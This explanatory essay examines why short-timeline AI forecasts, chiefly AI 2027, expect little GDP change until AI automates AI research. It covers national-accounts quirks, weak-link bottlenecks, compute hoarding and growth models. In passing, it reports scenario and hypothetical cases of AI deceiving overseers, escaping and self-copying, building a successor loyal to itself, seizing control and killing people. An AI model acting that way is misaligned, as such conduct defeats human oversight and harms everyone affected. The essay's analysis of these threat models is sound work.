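# Why short-timeline AI scenarios expect small economic effects before AI automates AI research, and what that does to the evidence

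## What do the scenarios say will happen to the economy, and when?

Short-timeline forecasts give substantial probability to AI matching top human experts at nearly all cognitive work by about 2030. Some of the people who make them expect output, productivity and employment to look fairly ordinary until shortly before AI reaches that level. They think AI companies will first use their systems to improve AI, and that the wider economy won't change much until those systems do most or all of that work, a stage forecasters call automated AI research. This is the research-first view. The opposing broad-automation view is that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research.

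The disagreement affects how much weight to give a flat productivity statistic. Someone with the broad-automation view would take it as a sign that powerful AI is still far off, but someone with the research-first view would expect much the same statistic in the last year before AI automates research.

The best-known version of the research-first story is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it stays a few months ahead of its rivals. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. Lifland is a forecaster with a strong competitive record, and Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it livelier. The five wrote the scenario one period at a time, each building on the last, then scrapped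 the whole draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. They said they aimed for predictive accuracy, and they chose concrete numbers so that others could check years later who had been right.

The title *AI 2027* is a little misleading. According to a November 2025 note from the authors, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and their medians were somewhat later. A long tail of later dates puts a forecast's median after its most likely year. For example, if a forecast gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, all earlier years 10 percent combined, and each later year 10 percent until the total reaches 100, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029. Lifland's median for the scenario's main coding milestone was 2030, and *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), the blog post that announced the project,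 has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The months below are therefore the dates in one storyline, and the order of events matters more for the economic question than the dates do.

### The terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services a country produces in a given period. US GDP is a little over $30 trillion a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that government agencies and private forecasters usually expect real GDP, which adjusts for price changes, to grow by 2.0 percent a year in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. The study surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual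 growth of 2.5 percent. That is a small effect, half a percentage point above the medium-run baseline. It is worth about $150 billion a year, but an economist would struggle to distinguish it from ordinary fluctuation in any single year.

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when people work in better ways or get more equipment. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth left after subtracting the contributions of labor and capital, and economists use it as a rough measure of improvements in technology and organization. Suppose output grows 3 percent in a year, hours worked grow 1 percent, the stock of capital grows 3 percent, and capital earns a third of national income. Labor productivity has then grown about 2 percent. Capital accounts for 1 point of the output growth (a third of 3) and labor for about 0.7 (two thirds of 1), which leaves about 1.3 points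 of total factor productivity growth. A country that builds many data centers can therefore raise its labor productivity while its total factor productivity hardly changes.

The remaining terms come from the AI forecasters. A superhuman coder, the key milestone in *AI 2027*, is an AI that does any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. In later work, the AI Futures Project instead uses the automated coder milestone, which is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Strong AGI, a much later milestone, is an AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well as they can, but faster and more cheaply. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating coding or research to far exceeding humans.

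The research multiplier is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than without. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work with AI yields as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier takes into account the time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so it tends to be much lower than the coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' own work. It excludes gains from more computing power. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to those gains and half to better algorithms. If computing power grows at its usual pace, a multiplier of m therefore makes overall progress about (m + 1)/2 times as fast as normal. For a multiplier of 10, this formula gives 5.5, and they estimate that overall progress would be about 5 times as fast.

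None of this is an economic quantity. One company could reach a multiplier of 10 in a year when national GDP did nothing unusual.

### The economy through the end of 2026

AI 2027 describes little noticeable economic change before late 2026. In mid-2025, AI agents are unreliable and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month, though many companies find some use for them. In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's research 1.5 times as fast, and outside the company "savvy people" automate the routine parts of their jobs.

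The economic effects grow in late 2026. OpenBrain releases a model ten times cheaper than its predecessor, and AI takes some jobs while creating others. The stock market has risen 30 percent over the year. The market for junior software engineers is in turmoil because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches. People who know how to manage and check teams of AIs earn a great deal. Ten thousand people march against AI in Washington.

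OpenBrain's revenue for the year is $35 billion, or about 0.1 percent of US GDP. Even that overstates its share of the economy, because GDP counts only value added and OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing that year. Customers may gain more than they pay. If the whole industry sells $100 billion of AI services, all to American firms, and each dollar spent produces three dollars of extra output, the gain is $300 billion, or about 1 percent of GDP. Such a market might take three years or so to build up, so the gain would add about a third of a point to annual growth. Even with these generous assumptions, that is less than the half point the survey respondents expected.

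A 30 percent rise in share prices is consistent with such small numbers, because investors pay for profits they expect in later years. The rise would show that many people believe something like the rest of the story, but not that AI had already raised output.

Spending on data centers, by contrast, enters GDP as soon as it happens. GDP adds up consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, and subtracts imports. Building a data center counts as investment even if no one ever uses its chips productively. Because imports are subtracted, a $10 billion data center with $6 billion of imported chips and servers adds $4 billion to American GDP.

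In the scenario's footnotes, which Manuel reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum, annual spending on data centers doubles to $400 billion during 2025, led by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The $200 billion increase equals roughly 0.65 percent of US GDP. Even if half of it went to imports or sites abroad, construction alone would add about a third of a percentage point to that year's growth. For late 2026, the scenario's dashboard lists capital expenditure of $1 trillion worldwide and $200 billion for OpenBrain, but the label beneath these figures is "cost of ownership" of active compute. They therefore describe the machines in use rather than a year's spending, and can't be meaningfully expressed as a share of annual GDP.

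AI's largest effect on GDP in these early years may thus come from spending on concrete, power equipment and servers. Such a boost would not contradict the research-first view, and it would not be evidence that AI had made any of its users more productive.

### 2027, inside the company and outside it

In the scenario, the public economy stops reflecting what the best AI systems can do in January 2027. The table shows both through the main story and the ending in which OpenBrain races ahead.

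| Date in the story | Inside OpenBrain | In the wider economy |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2 brings the research multiplier to 3; OpenBrain does not release it | No new product from the leading company |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder; multiplier 4 | No change described |
| May 2027 | Agent-3 remains in-house | Officials expect some time before job losses |
| June–July 2027 | Multiplier 10; OpenBrain releases the smaller Agent-3-mini | Hiring of new programmers nearly stops; a rush of apps and startups |
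| September–October 2027 | Agent-4 outdoes every human at AI research; multiplier 50 | Unemployment up 1 percent in a year, within its historic range |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | GDP grows very fast |

OpenBrain holds Agent-2 back because its safety team finds that the model might be able to escape and copy itself, and because the company would in any case rather use the model for research than sell it. According to a footnote, further training still brings such large gains that there is no particular reason to stop and release a product. Apart from spies, only about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials know Agent-2's full abilities, so economists outside that group have nothing to measure.

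By May, officials in Washington agree that AGI is probably imminent and wonder whether an economic crisis will follow. They are reassured that OpenBrain has released neither Agent-2 nor Agent-3 and has no near-term plans to, which gives "some breathing room before any job loss". This is the closest the main text comes to a causal claim about the economy, namely that jobs are lost when a company sells a capable system. In the scenario, OpenBrain has such a system for months without selling it.

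The way statisticians compile national accounts would widen the gap. When a company does research for its own use, there is no sale price, so statisticians value the research at what it cost. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which Kokotajlo and colleagues equate with 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. That is nominally 1.5 million engineers, who at $300,000 each would cost $450 billion a year, or about 1.5 percent of US GDP. OpenBrain spends about 6 percent of its computing budget to run the copies, which on the 2026 bill comes to $2.4 billion. The accounts would record only about that much, roughly two orders of magnitude less than the wage figure. The wage figure does overstate what the work is worth, because so much coding runs into bottlenecks elsewhere, which is why the scenario gives a multiplier of "only" 4.

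In July, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. The broad-automation view treats the arrival of a cheap remote worker like this as the start of the transformation. In this scenario, it reaches customers four months after coding is fully automated and a month after research inside OpenBrain reaches ten times the speed it would have without AI.

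Investors quickly put billions into startups that build on the model, small teams make polished video games in a month, and several credible companies set out to disrupt almost every white-collar profession. By August, the White House is offering job training and unemployment insurance to a hostile public and pointing to a historic stock market boom.

### How much of "small effects" is on the page

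AI 2027 gives no growth rate for GDP or productivity before the story splits into its two endings. It does give employment figures, in a footnote about October 2027, seven months after the superhuman coder arrives. According to Manuel's copy, AI by then does 25 percent of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024 but has also created some new ones. Unemployment has risen 1 percent over twelve months and remains well within its historic range, and economists still disagree about what AI is doing.

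These figures are less consistent with a quiet economy than they appear. If remote jobs made up a fifth of all employment in 2024, AI would be doing the work of 5 percent of the workforce. If the rise in unemployment is meant as one percentage point, most of the displaced people must have found other work or stopped looking for it. If they all found work and their output is worth as much as before, national output is up by about 4 percent on top of its normal growth. If their output is worth half as much, the gain is 2 percent, which would double the growth of an ordinary year. Much of that gain would have come after July, when Agent-3-mini went on sale.

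So by the autumn of 2027 in the scenario, productivity may already be jumping, but not yet showing up in the statistics. Alternatively, displaced workers may have moved into much less valuable work or left the labor force. The scenario doesn't specify which. The footnote supports the claim that there will be no unemployment crisis before AI research is automated fairly well, but it is weaker support for the claim that productivity won't grow.

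The claim that the scenario predicts small effects on GDP is an inference. It is based on OpenBrain's modest revenue in 2026, the months in which the company keeps its best systems to itself, and the absence of any boom in output before December 2027. The inference is fair for the period up to March 2027 but shakier from July on. It also needs qualifying, because in the scenario AI affects programmers, shareholders and the construction industry well before anyone automates research. Summaries tend to leave this out.

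Kokotajlo has since stated the order outright, complaining in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published that AI companies are "automating their own jobs first instead of everything else". He considers this a bad choice by the companies and would prefer that they automate miscellaneous other jobs first and their own last.

The inference also depends on how fast takeoff is. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks within 2027, but they add that this could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster. If it took five years, products like Agent-3-mini would be on sale long before superintelligence, firms would reorganize around them, and statistical agencies would have many quarters in which to record the result. Someone who fully accepts that AI research is automated first could therefore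 expect a five-year takeoff and predict large measured effects well before superintelligence. Effects stay small until superintelligence only if takeoff is fast, but the prediction for the period before the superhuman coder is much the same at either speed.

### The economy after takeoff

The story splits in October 2027, when a newspaper reveals that Agent-4 is probably working against its makers. A committee of company executives and officials votes on whether to keep using it.

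In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. By November Agent-4 has built a successor loyal to itself, and by December the AI is superintelligent. The story first mentions GDP in the 2027 holiday season, when it "is ballooning". The same passage says that December was probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, so the figure for the last quarter of 2027 would appear near the end of January 2028. In this scenario, anyone waiting for GDP to confirm a takeoff would get the figure too late to act on it.

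OpenBrain releases the system, Agent-5, to the public around the middle of 2028. GDP growth becomes "stratospheric" and tax revenue rises with it. People lose their jobs but mostly do not mind, because AI advisers in government manage the change well and politicians are generous. AI directs human workers in building factories in special economic zones, which are free of the usual regulations. By the end of the year, the factories produce a million robots a month. By late 2029 most people live on a luxurious basic income or go through the motions of their old jobs, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

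The slowdown ending delays the boom by some months. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to weaker systems that humans can monitor, at first with a multiplier of about 20. Congress passes payments for displaced workers, modeled on the COVID-19 checks. By February 2028 the newest model beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and ordinary people see job losses accelerating. OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, starts converting car factories to make robots. Converting a tenth of American car plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. Superintelligence follows in April, a public release in May and "stratospheric" growth by October. In this ending humans stay in charge, poverty disappears, and wealth inequality grows enormously.

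The endings give only one figure for the size of the boom, which is that economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 32, over a few years. The authors estimate that today's world economy doubles about every twenty years, which corresponds to growth of around 3.5 percent a year. At 32 times that speed, it would double in seven or eight months. They reason that a modern car plant produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, so an economy of robots that build robots and factories might copy itself about as fast, as long as raw materials hold out. The research multiplier does not enter this estimate directly, because even with superintelligent designers, growth by then is limited by how fast physical equipment can be bought, assembled and transported.

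In the race ending, the first sign of a GDP boom comes nine months after the superhuman coder, while in the slowdown ending, extremely fast growth comes nineteen months after it. In both endings, the economy transforms only after superintelligence exists.

### Other scenarios

Kokotajlo had already written the early part of such a story in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He used the same method, writing a history of 2022, taking it as given, writing 2023, and so on up to 2026. In the story, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, the year AI assistants finally arrive. When a reader asked about GDP growth in this world, Kokotajlo replied that nothing interesting had happened to it yet. He was firmer in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, where he recalled specifically predicting no GDP growth from AI in 2026.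 He added that, if anything, he had slightly underestimated how widely people would use AI.

In the essay, he forecast that AI would be widely used but have no effect on output, so his expectation of flat GDP did not depend on low adoption. He also had an unfinished continuation in which takeoff begins and AI takes over in 2027. Four years before *AI 2027*, and before ChatGPT, his scenario therefore already went from an ordinary economy one year to an AI takeover the next, so he did not invent this sequence to explain disappointing productivity figures.

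The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and it puts large economic effects before superintelligence. The United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the meantime, AI at about the level of top experts spreads through the economy. Rodriguez and Cox report GDP growth of about 85 percent by 2032–33, a treaty limit of one doubling of the economy per year, and only 8 percent of Americans in work by 2036–37.

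Before superintelligence arrives, the same people expect little economic change in one scenario and explosive change in the other. The scenarios differ in how long highly capable AI is available for ordinary work before something far stronger replaces it. According to the interview, if progress stopped at the mid-2026 level, AI would have a much smaller effect, a transformation on the scale of the internet over twenty years. Spread over that long, the change would be modest in any one year's statistics.

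In a scenario that Euronews (2026) summarized in February, AI lowers output in the short run, so its effect would appear in economic statistics as a slump. By 2027, AI agents run in the background of people's devices, write all computer code, handle research projects that last weeks, and manage their users' spending. Displaced white-collar workers crowd into worse-paid jobs and push wages down. The US economy enters a recession by mid-2027, and unemployment is above 10 percent by 2028.

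The scenario that Euronews describes and *AI 2027* give AI similar abilities in 2027, since machines write the code in both. They differ over who can use those abilities: the capable agents Euronews describes are already on everyone's devices, while in *AI 2027* OpenBrain keeps its superhuman coder in its own data centers and sells the public a smaller version four months later.

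## Why would large economic effects wait until AI automates AI research?

The year before he wrote *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that growth in world output is a poor guide to how near dangerous AI is. Some people had told him that anyone who saw a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2032 should think it nearly as likely that the world economy would be growing 8 percent a year by 2025. Others said that such AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise it would already have massive economic applications. Both arguments assume that AI would raise growth gradually.

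Kokotajlo looked instead at when people would lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, which he called the point of no return. Better AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. To speed up the world economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people do, and firms may then need years to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. To gain influence over a government, AI might need only political skill, and a single system that costs a million dollars a day could be cheap for that purpose. An AI might bring about the point of no return by doing even less, such as persuading officials that a faulty safety method had worked.

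Suppose AI that can do most office work arrives in 2028 and takes four years to spread through the economy. AI that can deceive its overseers arrives in 2030 and needs only a year to secure its position. People lose control in 2031 and growth picks up in 2032, even though the commercially useful AI came first. Faster growth can serve as a warning only if the economically useful abilities arrive early enough, or spread fast enough, to raise growth before the dangerous abilities lead to a loss of control. Kokotajlo thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who expected the loss of control and the faster growth to come close together.

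That may be unfair to the other side, because the two sets of abilities could easily have a common source. Running a business and outmaneuvering a government both require competence at long, messy tasks. Kokotajlo answered that if all the important skills arrive together, takeoff is fast and there is no warning from growth anyway. But skills that arrive together can still improve slowly. If they took ten years to go from useful to dangerous, AIs with weaker versions of them would have plenty of time to raise output. He conceded that his arguments were not conclusive and that people might lose control only years after growth speeds up. His essay makes a good case that growth could stay slow as danger approaches, but a weaker case that it will.

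The essay is also about losing control of AI, which is a different event from automating AI research, but two of his cases connect them. In one, rival superpowers enter a kind of cold war and keep most of the best AI research off the market, so AI could speed up growth but doesn't. In the other, which he called a "sonic boom", AI research tools improve faster than they spread. If a new generation of tools appears every six months and each takes three years to affect output, six newer generations will exist by the time the first affects GDP, and one of them might be dangerous almost immediately. OpenBrain in *AI 2027* fits both cases.

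### The colonial precedent

Kokotajlo used European colonialism as his historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Yet in David Roodman's model of world output, growth in 1700 was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and it picked up strongly only around 1850. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff than Kokotajlo does, has compared takeoff to an Industrial Revolution 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would take 1.5 to 15 years.

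The example of European conquest shows that power can shift a long way before world output changes. However, Europeans conquered with ships and guns and industrialized with steam engines, which were separate inventions. With AI, the same model might be good at both politics and accounting, so the long gap between conquest and growth may not recur.

World output was also an especially bad indicator in this period because epidemics killed much of the population of the Americas, which lowered world output while conquest enriched Spain. Someone counting silver shipments or armed merchant vessels would have noticed a change that wasn't visible in world output. This supports Kokotajlo's complaint about GDP, but it also suggests that narrower economic measures can give a warning when GDP doesn't.

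Kokotajlo himself advised against relying heavily on the analogy. He found no clear historical counterpart to an AI that turns against its makers. He also suggested that computers and the internet might correspond to the ships, and AI to the steam engine. On that reading, growth does speed up at the AI stage.

### The tasks AI cannot do

None of this explains why the economic delay should be the longer one. One possible reason is that the tasks AI can't do limit the gain from the tasks it can do.

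Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI does eight hours of the work instantly. The worker can then finish five jobs in the time one used to take, but no more, however good the AI becomes at its part. If AI takes over three of the ten hours, the worker can produce at most about 1.4 times as much. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that the AI costs nothing, nobody has to check its work, and the worker puts every saved hour into the remaining tasks.

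Economists call the remaining tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for how much these tasks limit output. If the tasks that make up a share s of GDP became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by 1/(1 − s), raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0.5 the power is exactly 1, which gives the fivefold and 1.4-fold limits above. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which makes the limits much lower. At σ = 1 or more, infinite output of a single task would make total output infinite, which is one reason they think the true value is below 1.

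The table applies their formula to several shares.

| Share of GDP made infinitely productive | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (all software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 33% (all cognitive labor) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 5 | 125 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The row for cognitive labor is based on the assumptions that labor earns two thirds of GDP and that half of this pays for work someone could do remotely at a computer. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, even unlimited free cognitive labor would then raise output by less than a fifth.

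In every column, most of the gain comes near the end. Jones (2026) likewise concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up a lot only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. His example is that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review more sympathetic to the idea of very fast growth, adds that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so if full automation is possible at all, it is hard to see how explosive growth would not follow.

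Jones also points out that weak links may make AI dangerous sooner. Raising output requires strengthening nearly every link in the chain, while someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one, for example by using an AI with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system. This fills a gap in Kokotajlo's argument by explaining how AI could be dangerous when it is excellent at only a few tasks, before it is good enough at almost all of them to transform the economy.

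Even if weak links severely limited the gains, AI would noticeably raise GDP if it took over office work quickly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it, gives a gain of 19 percent from replacing all cognitive labor. The editor thinks changes of this size would take a few decades. Spread over twenty years, a 19 percent gain adds less than a percentage point to annual growth, but over five years it adds about three and a half points, nearly tripling the usual 2 percent. For output to stay flat, AI must also be doing much less of the work than it could, or doing it only at companies that do not sell the results.

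The size of σ is also in dispute. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take these bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), forecasts at least 30 percent growth by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

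AI research has weak links too, which makes the research-first view harder to defend. If AI writes all the code instantly but people still choose the experiments and wait for the results, research speeds up by a limited factor, just as GDP does. *AI 2027* puts the research multiplier at only 4 when coding is fully automated. Anyone who uses weak links to explain small economic effects therefore has to explain why AI research would have fewer or less severe bottlenecks than the economy as a whole. Such a difference is plausible, because researchers work almost entirely on computers, whereas builders, nurses and farmers do not.

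### What companies train for and what they sell

AI companies decide which tasks their models learn first. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), an essay on automation inside AI companies, argues that every serious competitor is trying to automate one job, AI research. Progress on that job speeds up all later progress, while a model that is better at teaching or writing fiction does not help build the next model. It would make sense to automate those other occupations quickly afterward, with far better AI. The essay forecasts a year or two in which public models do much worse than they could at anything unrelated to AI research, because the best staff are working on automating that research.

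If this is right, AI would automate researchers' work steadily but teachers' work suddenly. It would also explain why coding agents were the only competent agents of 2025. But there are simpler explanations: programmers produce huge amounts of text to train on, a computer can often check whether code works, and businesses pay well for it. So a company with no interest in automating research might also have started with code.

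The argument makes an exception for work that earns money or attracts investors, which may be most of the economy. A company that has to pay for data centers has a strong reason to sell to banks, hospitals and law firms, which want more than code. Programming skills can also carry over to other work, since an agent that learns to plan a long programming job, keep track of files and recover from errors has learned much of what an office assistant needs. According to the essay, skills will probably generalize somewhat in this way, though less than when companies trained mainly on text from all over the internet. Companies that try to automate research first may also end up automating other work sooner. Research depends on judgment about which ideas are worth trying, which companies do not yet know how to train for directly, and it may take months to find out whether an idea was good.

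Companies can also keep their best models and computing power for themselves. At the end of 2026, the leading companies do have stronger models than the ones they sell, as the research-first view expects. How much this delays economic effects depends on the length of the gap. If internal models are six months ahead, customers get each new ability six months late, and output follows the same path half a year behind. That delay matters a great deal once AI research has accelerated so much that a model from the spring is far out of date by autumn, but before then it can't explain several years of weak growth.

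Competition also limits the gap. If one company holds a model back, a competitor a few months behind can sell an equivalent one and take its customers. Holding models back for longer would probably require an agreement among companies or a government that takes charge. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected a government to take charge. In his outline of *Situational Awareness* (2024), published by Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), some form of government AGI project begins by 2027 or 2028.

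Computing power is harder to assess. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an early 2025 essay in Inference Magazine, suggests that AI companies use about 60 percent of their computing power to serve customers, 30 percent to train the next model and 10 percent for experiments, but describes these numbers as extremely rough guesses. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* reports that no public study had measured how a whole AI company allocates its resources. If the guesses are about right, AI companies use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than hoarding it.

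A company could change how it splits its computing power once its models became good enough at research. The same magazine essay quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's estimate that the Gemini program would be perhaps five times as fast with ten times the computing power. Suppose that relationship holds for experiments, and a company moves half of its customers' share to them. Experiments then get 40 percent of the computing power instead of 10, four times as much, and research runs about 2.6 times as fast. A company with patient investors might accept losing half its sales capacity, but one that relies on revenue to pay for its chips would find it much harder.

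Even then, customers might notice little. If the company doubled its total computing power while halving the customers' share, it could serve as much demand as before. Hoarding holds down AI's contribution to output only if the customers' share shrinks faster than the total grows. Even accurate data on shares would therefore not be enough to show whether hoarding is having this effect.

### Slow adoption and skipped models

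People usually take a long time to make full use of a new technology. Inference Magazine gives the standard examples. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the American economy until 1920. The microprocessor came out in 1971, but computers began to show up in productivity statistics only in the mid-1990s. Steam engines added 0.2 percent a year to productivity growth for twenty years, then 0.38 percent a year for another twenty. Electric lighting and home computers each took about thirty years to reach half of households.

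Suppose AI spreads ten times faster than that and reaches half of its eventual use in three years. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. At an even pace, AI would reach only an eighth of its eventual use in those nine months, so takeoff would be over before most firms had changed how they work.

AI has advantages that electricity lacked. Customers already have computers and internet connections, so a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Productive use takes more than access, since a hospital, for example, still has to decide who is liable for a mistake and which staff should do what. But the historical delays involved technologies that couldn't speed up their own adoption, whereas capable AI could write the software that connects it to a firm's records and train the people who use it.

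Despite this history, Inference Magazine used its own model to forecast that AI would add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably toward the lower end. Even 3 points would more than double normal American growth. The magazine expected bottlenecks and gradual change but still predicted an effect that any statistical agency would detect.

A five-year takeoff would still leave time for an economic boom before superintelligence. Slow adoption can explain why GDP shows little effect if someone already expects takeoff within months, but it isn't a reason to expect takeoff that soon.

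Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that firms may never fully adopt the models that come before AGI. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* defines his AGI as a system that could directly replace a remote AI researcher or engineer. Earlier models are useful, but to get much value from them, a firm has to reorganize its work around their weaknesses, connect them to its software, and check their output. A drop-in remote worker would need far less of this, because it could join the company, read the documents, and use the same programs as everyone else. If such workers arrive before firms have finished integrating the earlier models, much of those models' potential never reaches GDP, and economic value jumps when the better models appear.

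This can happen without anyone deciding to wait, because integration is slow. But waiting may also be sensible. Imagine a project that costs $10 million and saves $6 million a year. The firm loses $4 million if a drop-in worker makes the project obsolete after one year, and gains $8 million if it stays useful for three. The firm breaks even after twenty months, so a manager who expects AGI sooner than that should hold off.

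Few managers are likely to be so confident about the date, though, and those who doubt short timelines will go ahead. Much of the spending also remains useful when a firm changes models. A firm that has cleaned up its records, set access rights and decided who checks the output can often switch to a newer model with little extra effort. If half of the $10 million remains useful, the firm is $1 million ahead even if the old model lasts only a year. The argument for waiting is strongest for spending on elaborate workarounds for a model's particular weaknesses, and weaker for other spending.

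The claim that adoption is inherently slow also fits poorly with drop-in AI workers, which need little integration and should spread much faster than electricity did. Growth would then follow soon after a company started selling them. Output could still stay flat before AGI, but the flat period would end sooner than it did for past technologies.

### The two feedback loops

Whether automated research leads to very fast growth is a separate question from how long the economy takes to react. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) study the first question with a growth model in which research in one field can make research in others more productive. For instance, better chips allow more AI experiments, and better AI helps engineers design chips. The model is semi-endogenous, meaning that new ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires ever more research effort. With a fixed number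 of human researchers, progress would gradually slow.

AI can supply the extra effort through two loops. In the technological loop, better AI does more or better research, which produces better AI. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and people invest part of the extra income in more computers, laboratories and research, which improve technology further. If the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, growth becomes explosive, meaning that it speeds up without limit.

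A simplified case with a single field shows how the condition works. Suppose that every 1 percent increase in research effort eventually improves technology by 1.5 percent, and that every 1 percent improvement in technology raises research effort by 0.5 percent through the technological loop, because AI does some of the research. A 1 percent improvement in technology then leads to another improvement of 0.75 percent (0.5 times 1.5), then one of about 0.56 percent, and so on. The improvements level off at a total of 4 percent.

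If an economic loop also funds another 0.2 percent of research effort for each 1 percent improvement, one trip around both loops turns 1 percent into 1.05 percent (0.7 times 1.5). Each round is then larger than the last, so growth keeps accelerating, as it does whenever this product is above 1. With several fields, the test applies to the whole network, so a field that falls short by itself can still be part of an explosion if progress in the others speeds it up enough.

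Weak links make the condition harder to meet. As AI gets better at the tasks it already does, the human tasks hold research back more and more, and the 0.5 in the example falls toward zero unless automation keeps reaching new tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, contrasts the model with Jones's work because Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. But Jones and Tonetti would not rule that out, since growth also explodes in their fast case.

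Growth can take decades to explode even after feedback passes the threshold. Jones and Tonetti calculate a comparable measure of feedback, with a threshold of 1, and get 0.95 for American business as a whole and 2.06 for the computer industry. At the lower value, growth reaches 19 percent a year, but only after a very long transition. At the higher value, growth explodes, but only after about forty years, because the weak links stop limiting it only gradually. *AI 2027* depends on a feedback loop that is fast as well as strong. Software allows faster feedback than factories do, because a company can test and install an improved algorithm in weeks.

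The order of events depends on which loop pushes growth past the threshold. The technological loop can run almost entirely inside a few companies, without national output rising first. The economic loop depends on the economy already growing faster, because that growth funds the additional research. Investors can reduce this dependence by paying for chips in advance because they expect later profits, but that spending stops if the profits never come.

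In the example, the product is 0.75 for a company with only the technological loop, so its research can't take off until the rest of the economy grows. If AI did enough of the research to raise the 0.5 to 0.7, the product would reach 1.05 without any GDP growth.

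## Could AI transform ordinary work before it automates research?

An AI company might in principle push its own research past that threshold while the rest of the economy stayed the same. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think this is unlikely. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, they defend the broad-automation view. They add that even if AI did automate research first, a shortage of experiments would soon limit progress.

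### How much growth comes from research

Erdil and Barnett start with the sources of past growth. From 1988 to 2022, American labor productivity grew about 1.9 percent a year and total factor productivity about 0.8 percent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that 0.8 to private research and development (R&D). Public R&D contributed about the same amount. Together they account for half of the growth in total factor productivity, but only about 20 percent of the growth in labor productivity. About half of labor productivity growth came from more capital per worker, and much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job.

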